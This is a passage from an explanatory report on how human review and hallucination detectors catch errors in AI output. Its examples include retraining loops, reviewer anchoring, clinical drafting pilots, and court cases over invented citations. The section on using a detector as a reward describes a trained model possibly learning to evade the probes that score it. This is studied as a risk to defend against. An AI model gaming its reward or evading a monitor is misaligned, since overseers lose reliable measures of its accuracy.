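5. It retrains the detector or the model.
6. It sets a new threshold, using labelled answers that it kept out of the training data.
7. It tests the new version on a frozen set, a fixed collection of labelled answers that it never uses for training or for choosing thresholds.
8. It runs the new version beside the old one on live traffic, without letting the new one decide anything.
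9. It releases the new version if the results are better, and keeps the old one in case it has to switch back.

The reason in step 1 matters because reviewers also rewrite correct answers, for example to make them more polite. If the system records only that the text changed, a polite rewrite looks like a corrected hallucination, and the detector learns to flag curt answers.

In step 2, the team needs to know why reviewers disagreed. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025) separates plausible differences of opinion from annotation errors. Careful reviewers may disagree over whether a policy of "14 days" supports the answer "about two weeks", but if one of them misread 14 as 40, the team only has to correct the label.

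*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI looked for wrong labels in the training data for its content-moderation classifier. Researchers split the data in half, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other. They then audited a random sample of the examples where the model's prediction differed from the label. If more than 30% of the audited labels were wrong, people relabelled all the examples with mismatches. Relabelling these examples is safer than deleting them, because some have correct labels that the model failed to predict, and those are the most useful for training it.

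A retrained detector usually needs a new threshold. A team might train on equal numbers of hallucinated and sound answers when only 3% of live answers contain a hallucination. A score of 50% would then mean only about a 3% chance of hallucination in live use, even if the detector was perfectly calibrated on the training mix.

Running a new model alongside its predecessor can reveal problems that a frozen test set is too old or too small to show. *PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pinterest did this for three weeks before releasing a new content-quality model.

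### What a correction can change

If a reviewer corrects the return period in the shop chatbot's answer from 30 days to 14, the team can use the correction to change the threshold, the detector or the model that writes the answers.

- **Threshold.** If the detector scored the answer just below the threshold, lowering the threshold would catch similar answers. This is quick, but it also produces more false alarms.
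- **Detector.** Retraining can teach the detector to give such answers higher scores. This can reduce both false positives and false negatives, but it requires many labels and a new round of tests.
- **Generating model.** The team can retrain the model, or the system that looks up documents for it, so that it gives the right answer in the first place. This lowers the base rate, and with it the detector's precision. The detector's error rates may change too, because the errors that remain may be of a different kind.

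A correction can also reach the generating model without retraining. In *Autoresearch for Marketplace Catalogs* (2026), reviewers comment on automatically generated catalogues of services in a shared spreadsheet, and the generator reads unresolved comments on its next run. The system has been in production since April 2026, but the paper gives no error rates to show how much the comments help.

### Airbnb's pilot

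The most detailed field trial took place at Airbnb. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, describe a pilot with 40 support agents (people, not AI agents) who answered US customers by message and had hours to reply. For each case, the system looked up relevant documents and drafted two replies. The agent then made four kinds of annotation:

- which reply was better, and by how much
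- whether they used it, and why
- whether the documents behind it were relevant
- what information was missing

The pilot covered more than 5,000 cases, and each agent annotated about 11 a day. The median times for the four steps add up to just under six minutes per case, so a typical agent may have spent about an hour a day on annotation. Zhao and colleagues report that these agents stayed about as productive as agents who didn't annotate.

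Staff previously annotated old conversations separately from live work, and each model update took three months. The new process cut this to weeks. The table compares the original system with versions retrained on each kind of annotation.

| Measure | Original system | Retrained on separate annotations | Retrained on live annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall@75 (share of relevant documents among the 75 retrieved) | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
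| Precision@8 (share of the top eight documents that are relevant) | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
| Helpfulness | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Citation correctness (overlap with the documents a person cited) | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Response correctness | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

Response correctness, which covers factual accuracy and adherence to policy, is the closest of these measures to a hallucination rate. The share of incorrect replies fell by about a fifth, from 14.9% to 11.8%. But retraining on separate annotations had already lowered it to 13.2%, so the live annotations account for less than half of the improvement.

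Even that improvement is uncertain. The test data were the most recent tenth of the live annotations, which favours models trained on labels from the same people and process. Zhao and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these scores. If the test set had about 500 cases, each correctness score would have a margin of error of about three percentage points, as large as the improvement itself.

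The pilot retrained the models that retrieve documents, rank them and write replies, but not a hallucination detector, and the paper reports no false positive rate. The pilot is good evidence that a company can collect corrections during ordinary work and use them quickly, but it doesn't show whether such corrections make a detector more accurate.

#### Filtering the labels

Airbnb used a language model to remove annotations that conflicted with what the agent had done or that involved a reply straying from its instructions. For example, an agent might mark a policy as irrelevant and then use it to advise the customer. The filter removed 14.3% of the examples for the retrieval and ranking models and 34.5% of those for the generating model.

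Recall@75 was 0.708 with the filter and 0.670 without it, while citation correctness was 0.131 with it and 0.112 without. Response correctness was 0.880 either way. The filter seems to have helped the system find and cite documents without making its replies more accurate. However, three of the five scores without the filter are identical to the scores for separate annotations in the main comparison. This may be a coincidence, but it is a reason to treat the size of the gain with caution.

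In another test, training on agents' preferences alone raised helpfulness from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered citation correctness from 0.123 to 0.109. When the researchers kept only preferred replies that agents had also used, helpfulness was 0.718 and citation correctness rose to 0.137. People may prefer a reply that reads well even if its sources are wrong, so a team that wants fewer hallucinations shouldn't rely on preferences alone.

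#### When to ask for annotations

Agents in a live chat can't spend several minutes on annotations while the customer waits. Zhao and colleagues used about 2,000 cases to test whether agents could annotate after the conversation instead. They measured how often checks by people and a language model agreed with the agents' annotations.

Agreement on missing information was 76.5% when agents annotated immediately and 63.9% when they waited, perhaps because they forgot what they had to look up. Timing made no meaningful difference to the other three kinds of annotation, so Zhao and colleagues recommend recording missing information immediately, where response times allow, and leaving the rest until later.

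Training on a mixture of old and new annotations, rather than new ones alone, improved precision@8 by 8% on old cases and 4% on recent ones.

### Detectors retrained on reviewers' verdicts

No published field trial seems to have retrained a hallucination detector on working reviewers' corrections and measured both error rates before and after. The fine-tuned detector in *HalluPeer* improved on both rates, but it learned from errors inserted by a language model. Content moderation and other kinds of quality control are closer parallels for the feedback loop, but not for the task.

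#### Choosing what to label

Active learning means asking people to label only the examples a model is expected to learn most from. It is useful when errors are rare. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled, so 10,000 random prompts would contain about four examples.

The prompts chosen for labelling were a mix of random ones, ones with high scores from the current classifier, and ones with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. For rare categories, active learning found up to 22 times as many examples of undesired content and improved performance up to tenfold. Those multiples don't show how the false positive and false negative rates changed.

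Active learning can also choose examples for retraining the generating model. *Hallucination Diversity-Aware Active Learning for Text Summarization* (2024) tests this by adding one annotation in each of 100 rounds. It uses existing reference summaries instead of human corrections, so it doesn't test whether reviewers could supply useful corrections at that pace.

#### Feeding false alarms back

When a reviewer rejects a flag, the team gets a hard false positive, a sound output that the detector wrongly flagged. An early version of OpenAI's classifier labelled a phrase hateful with high confidence even though it only named a demographic group. The researchers added 69,000 synthetic sentences that paired the same negative statements with either groups of people or objects such as blankets. Only the sentences about people were hateful, so the classifier had to learn from the whole sentence.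 Its average score for hateful content, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.417 to 0.551.

Training only on mistakes can have the opposite effect. At Pinterest, a model scores posts that simpler checks can't settle, then passes them or sends them to a person. Gao and colleagues used past data to simulate retraining this model on different kinds of example. The table shows the share of low-quality posts each version would have missed in the final month if it had passed the 30% or 50% of posts with the lowest scores.

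| Examples used for retraining | Missed when 30% of posts pass | Missed when 50% of posts pass |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.6% | 15.6% |
| Cases where the model was uncertain | 7.0% | 16.0% |
| A hybrid of strategies | 6.2% | 21.4% |
| Only the model's errors | 60.7% | 71.9% |

The version trained only on errors did worse than chance, since passing half the posts at random would miss about 50% of the low-quality ones. This is probably because its training set contains only sound posts that the model scored too high and bad posts that it scored too low. A model can fit those examples by reversing its old ranking, which makes it misrank the posts it used to get right.

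Pinterest's preferred method combines random, uncertain and recent cases. It rejects a training batch if the share of low-quality posts or the spread of scores differs too much from live traffic. In a test over six monthly updates that always passed half of posts and sent the other half to reviewers, the average miss rate was 21.7% without retraining, 17.7% with random examples and 13.3% with this method. Gao and colleagues give no false positive rate. Since the share sent to reviewers was fixed, catching more bad posts must also have meant sending fewer good ones, but the difference would be small if bad posts were rare.

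These retraining results come from replayed data. In live use, the new model let 42% of the difficult posts pass without review, compared with 20% for the old one, at a slightly lower estimated miss rate. This live result shows the benefit of a better model rather than of monthly retraining.

#### Changing a detector without retraining it

An operator can change an LLM judge by editing its instructions. Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues did this at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools (*When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, 2026). The company's 21 judges each check for one kind of fault, such as a factual error or excessive praise, and send suspect outputs to analysts.

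The team rewrote some instructions to have judges flag only clear or pervasive faults, and chose a suitable model for each judge. Many judges now also check a suspect output up to five times and flag it only if it fails every check. If a judge wrongly flags 10% of sound outputs and its mistakes are independent, requiring three failed checks cuts that rate to 0.1%, but it also cuts a recall of 90% to 73%. Both effects are usually smaller in practice, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes when it checks the same output again.

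Rohlfs and colleagues tested the judges on 2,482 outputs, producing about 52,000 verdicts. After the changes, precision rose from 0.6% (24 of 4,002 flags were correct) to 48.9% (43 of 88). If nearly all the outputs were sound, the false positive rate fell from about 7.6% to 0.09%.

There is less evidence about missed faults. The new judges caught all 570 severe faults in a synthetic test set, while some of the old ones had caught as few as 73% of theirs. But the team left out borderline cases, and in the larger test nobody labelled the outputs that the judges passed. The team also used both test sets to choose the new settings, so the results are probably somewhat better than they would be on data not used for that purpose.

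Other systems compare new content with a library of past cases, which people can update without retraining:

- *Case as Judge* (2026) gives each stored case its own similarity threshold, based on how many violations it would catch and how many safe posts it would wrongly flag. Moderators audit a sample of logged cases and correct their labels.
- *Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation* (2025) describes a system that can respond to a new trend within a day of receiving a few examples, compared with an average of five days to update a classifier. It caught over 95% of the relevant content in three trends, while the classifier caught less than 3%. The results include no false positive rate.

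A chatbot operator could similarly store the mistaken "30 days" answer and look for close matches. This should work well for repeated errors but won't help with new ones.

### How loops go wrong

#### Labels only for flagged answers

*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) shows how much a team can overlook if it checks only flagged content. On the social network Bluesky, 84% of the flagged posts that researchers checked were harmful. But in a random sample of all posts, the moderation service had flagged only 22% of the harmful ones. Retraining on flagged posts alone would give the service no examples of the harmful posts it missed.

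Treating every unflagged answer as sound would be even worse. In the running example, it would add 60 of the day's 300 hallucinations to the training data labeled as sound, and train the detector to keep missing them.

Adding a random sample of unflagged answers helps if the team weights them as it would in an audit. Pinterest stores every audited post's probability of selection for this purpose.

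#### Reviewers who copy the detector

Reviewers who see the detector's verdict may simply accept it. Suppose they confirm all 240 correct flags in the running example but also 30% of the 970 false alarms. They would mark 531 of the 1,210 flagged answers as hallucinations, and the detector's measured precision would be 44% instead of 20%. The next training set would contain 291 sound answers labelled as hallucinations, more than the 240 real ones.

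*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this kind of anchoring in an experiment with 410 annotators, who labelled themes in excerpts from community conversations. Five people read each excerpt. When annotators worked unaided, the majority agreed with 40% of GPT-4's labels. When they saw those labels as suggestions, agreement rose to 81–87%, depending on how the labels were presented.

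Seeing GPT-4's suggestions didn't make annotators faster, but it made the model look much better. GPT-4's F1 score was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones, although its own labels were the same. A team could mistake this difference for an improvement in the model. Agreement between reviewers wouldn't reveal the problem, because they would all be copying the same source. All five annotators agreed 38% of the time when GPT-4's labels were already highlighted on the screen, compared with 8% without suggestions.

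Expertise may not prevent anchoring. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators' agreement with a language model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% when they saw its suggestions.

The earlier study *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) had more favourable results. Students' acceptance of suggestions stayed at around 70% instead of rising as they got used to the model. They also corrected many of its errors, and their labels were more accurate than those of students without suggestions. Good suggestions can therefore improve labels, but labels made with a model's help shouldn't be the only evidence of that model's accuracy.

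Reviewers may anchor less on the detector's verdict when they can check a number against a policy than when they have to interpret a conversation. A team can measure anchoring by hiding the verdict on a random part of the queue and comparing those labels with the rest. The team should build the frozen set from labels that people made without seeing the verdict.

#### One reviewer's habits

If one reviewer handles all the legal questions, the detector may learn that reviewer's preferences as if they were facts about legal answers. For example, if the reviewer rejects every answer without a citation, the detector will learn to flag uncited answers, and a test using the same reviewer's labels will show high accuracy.

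There is only indirect evidence that a detector retrained on one reviewer's corrections learns that reviewer's habits. Huang and Lane found that annotators' habits affected detectors' scores across collections of labelled text, but they did not study a feedback loop with a single reviewer. A team can check for the problem by having other people label some of the same answers and testing the detector against their labels.

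#### A new model

New versions of the model that writes the answers can make errors that are new to the detector. Upgrading the detector can also change how many outputs pass. At MagicSchool, a supplier's upgrade to the model behind the factual-accuracy judge cut the share of outputs that passed from 97% to 11% in a day. It took the team time to confirm that the outputs hadn't become worse.

Detectors that read a model's internal states are especially hard to transfer to other models. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) examined attention heads, the parts of a model that determine which earlier words it draws on. One head gave a strong signal of hallucination in Llama-2-7B, but the head in the same position in Mistral-7B gave almost none. Across all positions, the signals in the two models were essentially uncorrelated.

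LEMON is a detector designed to ignore the order of the heads within each layer, so that it can recognise similar patterns in different places. The researchers trained it on five models and tested it on a sixth, repeating this until each of the six had been the test model. The scores below are for detecting which parts of an answer contained hallucinations, averaged over three tasks.

| Detector | Average AUROC on the new model |
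|---|---|
| LEMON | 0.694 |
| Probabilities the model gave to its words | 0.598 |
| Probe of internal activations | 0.514 |
| Earlier detector based on attention patterns | 0.481 |

The two ordinary trained detectors did no better than guessing. LEMON did better. It also scored 0.677 on ten other models with new kinds of question, compared with 0.538 for word probabilities. LEMON adds 6–8% to answer generation time.

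Bar-Shalom and colleagues don't report false positive rates at a chosen threshold. If scores for sound and hallucinated text follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.694 catches about 29% of hallucinated words at a false positive rate of 10%. The detector in the running example catches 80% of hallucinated answers at that rate. LEMON could give some protection when a new model arrives, but the team would still need to label that model's output. Some of the labels in this study came from a language model, so the scores partly measure agreement with that model.

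### Using a detector to train the model

A detector can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that it produces more of the outputs that earn high scores. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes of internal states to reduce hallucinations in Gemma 3 12B:

1. One probe finds factual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each is false.
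2. When a claim looks suspicious, the system asks the model to keep, retract or correct it.
3. Further probes score the retraction or correction.
4. Training rewards the model for responses that score well.

The probes learned from verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, not from those of human reviewers. Using the probes to provide the reward cost about $3,800 over 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini.

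The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Of those 58 percentage points, 10 came from the model making fewer false claims on its own, 13 from retracting or correcting false claims, and 35 from inserting these changes while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. An organisation that trained the model this way but switched off the probes in live use would therefore get only the 10% reduction.

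Training against a detector may teach a model to avoid detection instead of telling the truth. If a probe reads the activations of the model being trained, the model can score better by changing those activations while making the same false claim. Prasad and colleagues reduced this risk by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it read each response. Training could then affect the score only by changing the text, though a model might still learn wording that fools the probe.

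The probes that detect false claims still worked on the new model after training. Their precision was 85% and their recall 56% when the system inserted corrections into the answer, and 88% and 61% when it didn't, so they missed 39% to 44% of hallucinations. The paper doesn't give precision and recall at the same threshold before training, so we can't tell whether the probes had become less sensitive.

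Those probes also had an easier test than the reward probes, because training never rewarded the model for changing their scores. To test the reward probes, Prasad and colleagues generated 32 possible responses to each suspect claim and used the probes to pick the best. The selected responses were about equally successful whether the probes read the frozen copy or the newly trained model. This suggests that the probes could still rank responses after training, but the result comes from a single run. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that longer training might produce a model that evades the probes.

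The researchers used Gemini both to supply the training labels and to evaluate the final results. They also checked labels by hand, but any consistent errors by Gemini could have affected both the training labels and the evaluation. A team that uses a detector as a reward therefore needs fresh human labels on a random sample of the new model's answers. The detector's flag rate would fall whether the model had become more accurate or had only learned to avoid being flagged.

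## Workplace records, surveys and incident reports

Retraining on reviewers' verdicts only works if the reviewers read what they approve. Workplace logs record what people do with model output during ordinary work, when no researcher has planted errors or asked for annotations. They cover far more outputs than the experiments do, but they mostly record clicks and times, which can't show whether anyone noticed a mistake.

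### Drafted replies to patients

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal et al., 2025) analysed the audit logs of 75 staff at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. A language model drafted a reply to every patient message, and staff could start from the draft or write their own. They used 19.4% of the drafts. Use rose from 12% to 20% as the team refined the model's instructions.

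NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* counts a draft as used when someone chooses "Start with Draft". That click doesn't show whether the person then checked the draft, rewrote it or sent it unchanged.

The model also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that got no reply. The 19.4% is probably a share of the messages that staff answered, since otherwise nearly every reply would have started from a draft. If so, staff used about four of every 100 drafts.

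Replies that started from a draft took a median of 331 seconds, compared with 355 seconds for replies from scratch. If staff used four drafts per 100 messages, they would save about a minute and a half, but they would lose all of that by spending one second looking at each of the other 96 drafts. The 24-second difference may also overstate the time saved, because staff chose when to use a draft and may have done so for easier messages.

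A low rate of use may reflect people's preferences as well as errors in the drafts. Mandal and colleagues found that physicians favoured shorter drafts and support staff preferred more empathetic ones, so people probably rejected some drafts that contained no errors. A draft sent unedited may be sound, or the sender may not have read it. To tell which, somebody has to recheck a sample of the sent replies. Asking people why they used or rejected a draft, as Airbnb did in its pilot, also helps.

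#### Other live pilots

*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covered 23 studies, most of which used invented messages or a selection of past ones. The live pilots include those by Afshar, English, Garcia and their colleagues, and one at UC San Diego, reported in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale and colleagues, 2024). The table compares these pilots with the New York study.

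| Study | Scale | Drafts used | Measured effect on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandal and colleagues | Over 55,000 messages | 19.4% | Median of 331 seconds with a draft, 355 without |
| Garcia and colleagues | 9,621 drafts, 162 staff | 20% | No change in reading or writing time |
| English and colleagues | 21,323 drafts, 119 staff | 12% | Not measured |
| Afshar and colleagues | About 10,200 drafts | 17.5%, later 35.8% | Not measured |
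| Tai-Seale and colleagues | 10,679 replies, 122 physicians | – | Longer reading time, no change in reply time |

The rise to 35.8% in Afshar and colleagues' pilot came after nurses joined, so it may reflect who was using the tool rather than better drafts. Only 2.6% of drafts were used with little or no editing. If that is a share of all drafts, staff sent about one in seven of the drafts they used nearly unchanged.

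In *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern across live pilots. Staff used few drafts, edited nearly all of those they did use, and didn't consistently save time. In examples from Tai-Seale and colleagues' pilot, physicians kept the drafts' pleasantries but changed the substance. Frequent editing is mildly reassuring because it shows that staff read at least part of the draft, but an edit to one sentence doesn't show that they checked the others.

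Staff often felt better about the drafts than the time measurements would suggest. Garcia and colleagues found no time saved, but staff reported a lighter task load and less exhaustion. In another live pilot, 72% of the clinicians who answered a survey thought the tool could reduce mental effort, but only 41% thought it could reduce time spent on messages. Less effort is a benefit if people still check the drafts properly, but it could also mean that they are checking less.

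In one simulation that Hu and colleagues describe, eye specialists reported that AI drafts saved them time, but they were answering 21 invented questions and estimated the time themselves. In another, with 100 invented messages from cancer patients, about 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death if sent unedited. Neither result shows how much time the drafts would save or how much harm they would cause in a working clinic.

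#### Comparing drafts with past replies

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 2026 analysis of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. The researchers compared AI-generated replies with clinicians' replies and found that the AI replies were often too long, failed to ask follow-up questions or contained irrelevant or inaccurate medical details.

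In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking medicine for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI drafted a reply that the medicine might require some adjustment to her diet. The physician instead asked whether she might be pregnant. The draft could have been accurate throughout and still have left out the most important question.

The university reports that physicians may spend longer editing language-model drafts than writing their own replies. The researchers inferred this from differences between the texts and have not yet measured editing time. Comparing a draft with a past reply can overstate how much editing is needed, because two physicians would word their answers differently, and a busy physician may accept wording they wouldn't have chosen.

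The researchers report that adapting the models to individual physicians' writing styles reduced editing by 26%, but this figure also appears to be calculated from texts, so the same caution applies. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, says that physicians he works with save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that they would have to edit less than 30% of a draft for it to help substantially. The study didn't test either estimate.

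### Clinical notes

*For the record* attributes to human review a fall from 63.6% to 7.8% in the share of notes with clinically significant errors. Those figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), which studied 217 notes that physicians dictated in 2016. Speech-recognition software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist edited the text, and the physician reviewed and signed it.

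The technology is therefore ten years old, and no large language model wrote any of the notes. The software's mistakes included misheard words, such as "cereal" for "serial". The study also had two rounds of human review:

| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Number of such errors |
|---|---|---|
| Software output | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist's edits | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
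| Signed by the physician | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

Transcriptionists cut the number of significant errors by 91%, and physicians then cut the remaining errors by about half. The physicians' result is probably a better guide to how people review fluent AI drafts, because the transcriptionists had already removed most of the obvious mistakes. But these physicians were checking their own dictation, which should be easier than checking a model's claims. The estimate is also rough, because only 41 errors were left to find.

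The researchers may also have missed some errors. When two people independently annotated the same 33 notes, each missed about 22% of the errors the other marked. Most of the errors that only one person marked were minor changes to ordinary English words, so the researchers probably missed a smaller share of the significant errors.

#### Why omissions are harder to see

AI scribes record a consultation and use a language model to summarise the transcript as a note. A summary leaves things out, so the note can omit something important even if the transcript is perfect.

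An omission is harder for a reviewer to catch than a false statement, because nothing on the page shows that something is missing. A physician may notice a wrong drug dose in a note, but to catch a missing allergy they have to remember the conversation or go back to the recording, which may no longer exist. *For the record* notes that products differ in how long they keep recordings and transcripts, and that automatic deletion is preferable where appropriate. Deletion protects patients' privacy but can remove the evidence a reviewer would need.

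Detectors that check whether a source supports each sentence also miss omissions, because they score only the sentences in the note. To find omissions, a person or program has to go through the transcript and check that each important statement appears in the note.

In one example from Zhou and colleagues, a physician dictated a prescription for the opioid oxycodone every four hours "as needed", but the software left out the abbreviation for "as needed". Neither the transcriptionist nor the physician restored it, so the signed note read as an instruction to take the drug every four hours regardless of pain.

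Across the study, deletions made up 35% of errors in the software's output and 41% of errors in the signed notes. This is consistent with people finding omissions harder to catch, but the change is small, and few of these errors were clinically significant.

#### Error rates in notes from language models

Asgari and colleagues (2025) measured hallucinations and omissions in clinical notes written by a language model. *For the record* reports that 1.47% of the sentences in the notes were hallucinated and that the notes omitted 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. The researchers classed 44% of the hallucinations and 16.7% of the omissions as major, meaning they could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

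The two rates have different denominators, so comparing them directly understates how common omissions are relative to hallucinations. If a consultation had 100 sentences in its transcript and 30 in its note, these rates would give an average of about 0.4 hallucinated sentences and 3.5 omissions, or roughly eight omissions for every hallucination. For major errors, the ratio would be about three omissions for every hallucination.

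*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (Tzortzatou Nanopoulou, 2026) reports that Asgari and colleagues' sample was 12,999 sentences from 18 configurations of the system, so their average may hide large differences between configurations. Published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting such studies. Asgari and colleagues' rate is at the low end of that range, so a hospital shouldn't assume that its own AI scribe does as well.

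These error rates were measured before review, so they don't show how many of the errors physicians would catch or how long that would take. In one simulation cited in *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. Evidence on whether scribes save time overall is mixed, and studies whose authors declared financial ties to the product reported savings more consistently than those without such ties.

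### Surveys of practice

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed survey of how companies check AI agents. Of the 31 people who answered its question about evaluation methods, 23 (74%) included human checks. The paper reports that 74% of deployed agents depend mainly on human evaluation, but people could choose several methods, so selecting human checks didn't necessarily mean they relied on them most.

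Sixteen of the 31 respondents used an LLM judge, and 12 of those 16 also used human checks. Thirteen used fixed rules. Automatic checks therefore seem to supplement human checks more often than they replace them, at least among these respondents.

The researchers recruited people through an AI summit, an online course, a meetup and professional networks between July and October 2025. They received 306 valid responses, of which 86 described systems in production or pilot use. Every question was optional, so only 31 responses cover evaluation methods. These were not a random sample, and even if they had been, the 95% confidence interval for the 74% would run from about 55% to 88%. Pan and colleagues advise against reading their results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

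"Human evaluation" is also ambiguous. It can mean that experts validate answers during development, that users judge answers afterwards, or that staff approve an output before anyone acts on it. A company could therefore truthfully report human evaluation while releasing most answers without anyone reading them first.

Pan and colleagues conducted 20 interviews, starting with companies in their own professional network. At one company, an agent recommends how to handle problems in live computer systems, and engineers decide whether to carry out the recommendation. Every interviewed team that used an LLM judge combined it with human review. The judge scores its confidence in each response, experts check the low-scoring responses, and people also check a random sample of the high-scoring ones.

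The paper doesn't give the size of that random sample or the number of errors found in it, so we can't tell whether the sample is large enough to be useful. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark with expected answers and relied on comparisons between versions, user feedback and monitoring. Such teams may know that users prefer a new version without knowing how often it is wrong.

Some teams wait a long time to find out whether an agent has made a mistake. One interviewed company uses an agent to help clinicians get approval from insurers. The company may learn of a mistake only when a payment is lost or a patient's approval is delayed, and by then the agent could have repeated the mistake many times.

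Of the 60 survey respondents who answered a question about how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, 68% said ten or fewer. Frequent stops give people more chances to catch an error before it spreads, but the survey didn't measure how carefully they check the agent's work at each stop.

### When someone signs off invented material

A lawyer writing on Mondaq describes almost weekly news stories about lawyers or consultants caught with false citations. These stories don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many people used a model for similar work and checked it properly. The lawyer also points out that there is no good baseline for how often lawyers, before AI, cited cases they hadn't fully read.

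Incidents that become public are probably not typical. The other side in a court case has a strong reason to look up every citation, while nobody may ever look up the citations in an internal memo. Court orders and official statements are most useful for working out how a particular check failed.

#### *Mata v. Avianca*

Judge P. Kevin Castel's sanctions order of June 2023 describes a lawsuit in a New York federal court by an airline passenger who said a serving cart had injured him. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for research, and it invented six court decisions. Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing.

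LoDuca was responsible for checking what he signed. He could have looked up the cases from their citations, but he read the document for style and relied on Schwartz's research. Schwartz had been unable to find one of the cases and assumed it was unpublished or hard to access.

The airline's lawyers then told the court that they couldn't find several of the cases, and Judge Castel ordered copies. Schwartz asked ChatGPT for them and got invented text, along with replies that the cases were real. LoDuca signed the filing that contained this text. Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the cases after others questioned whether they existed.

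#### *Lacey v. State Farm*

The second case, from California, involved two law firms. In a May 2025 order, Michael Wilner, a special master the court had appointed to handle disputes over evidence, describes how a lawyer at Ellis George used AI tools to prepare an outline for a brief and sent it to K&L Gates. Lawyers there put the material into the brief without knowing that it came from AI or asking whether it did.

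Lawyers at both firms could see the brief's 27 citations, but nobody checked them. About nine were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases didn't exist. Wilner discovered the problem when he found the brief persuasive enough to look up the cases himself. After he asked about two of them, K&L Gates removed those two and sent back a brief that still had other errors. He ordered the firms to pay about $31,000.

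The second failure shows the risk of correcting only the errors someone reports. The two invented citations were good evidence that the rest of the research was unreliable, so the lawyers should have checked all of it.

#### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the department's system for penalising jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. The department published Deloitte's report in 2025. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, then found that the report cited works that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

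Deloitte was responsible for the report's accuracy, and the department could check the work before publishing it. Staff at both could see the footnotes, and the judgment was public. The department later said Deloitte had confirmed errors in some footnotes and references and would repay the final instalment of its fee. It also said the report's recommendations hadn't changed.

Deloitte disclosed in the corrected report that it had used GPT-4o for part of the work. It didn't attribute the false references to a language model, though that is their most likely source. It's unclear whether anyone at Deloitte or the department had the specific job of checking the references.

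#### A signature is not a check

In both court cases, the lawyers could have caught the invented decisions by looking them up, which takes a few minutes and usually gives a clear answer. The physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation had a harder task, because they had to recognise medical errors in plausible-looking text. Better training in spotting errors might help them.

An organisation could have a program look up every reference and require whoever signs the document to record which sources they opened. The program would catch invented cases, but a person would still have to read the real ones to check whether they support the argument.

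#### The legal duty of oversight in the EU

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those for recruitment or credit scoring, so that human overseers can understand the systems' limits, guard against automation bias, override the output and stop the systems. The duties for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, under an amendment that the National Law Review reported in July 2026.
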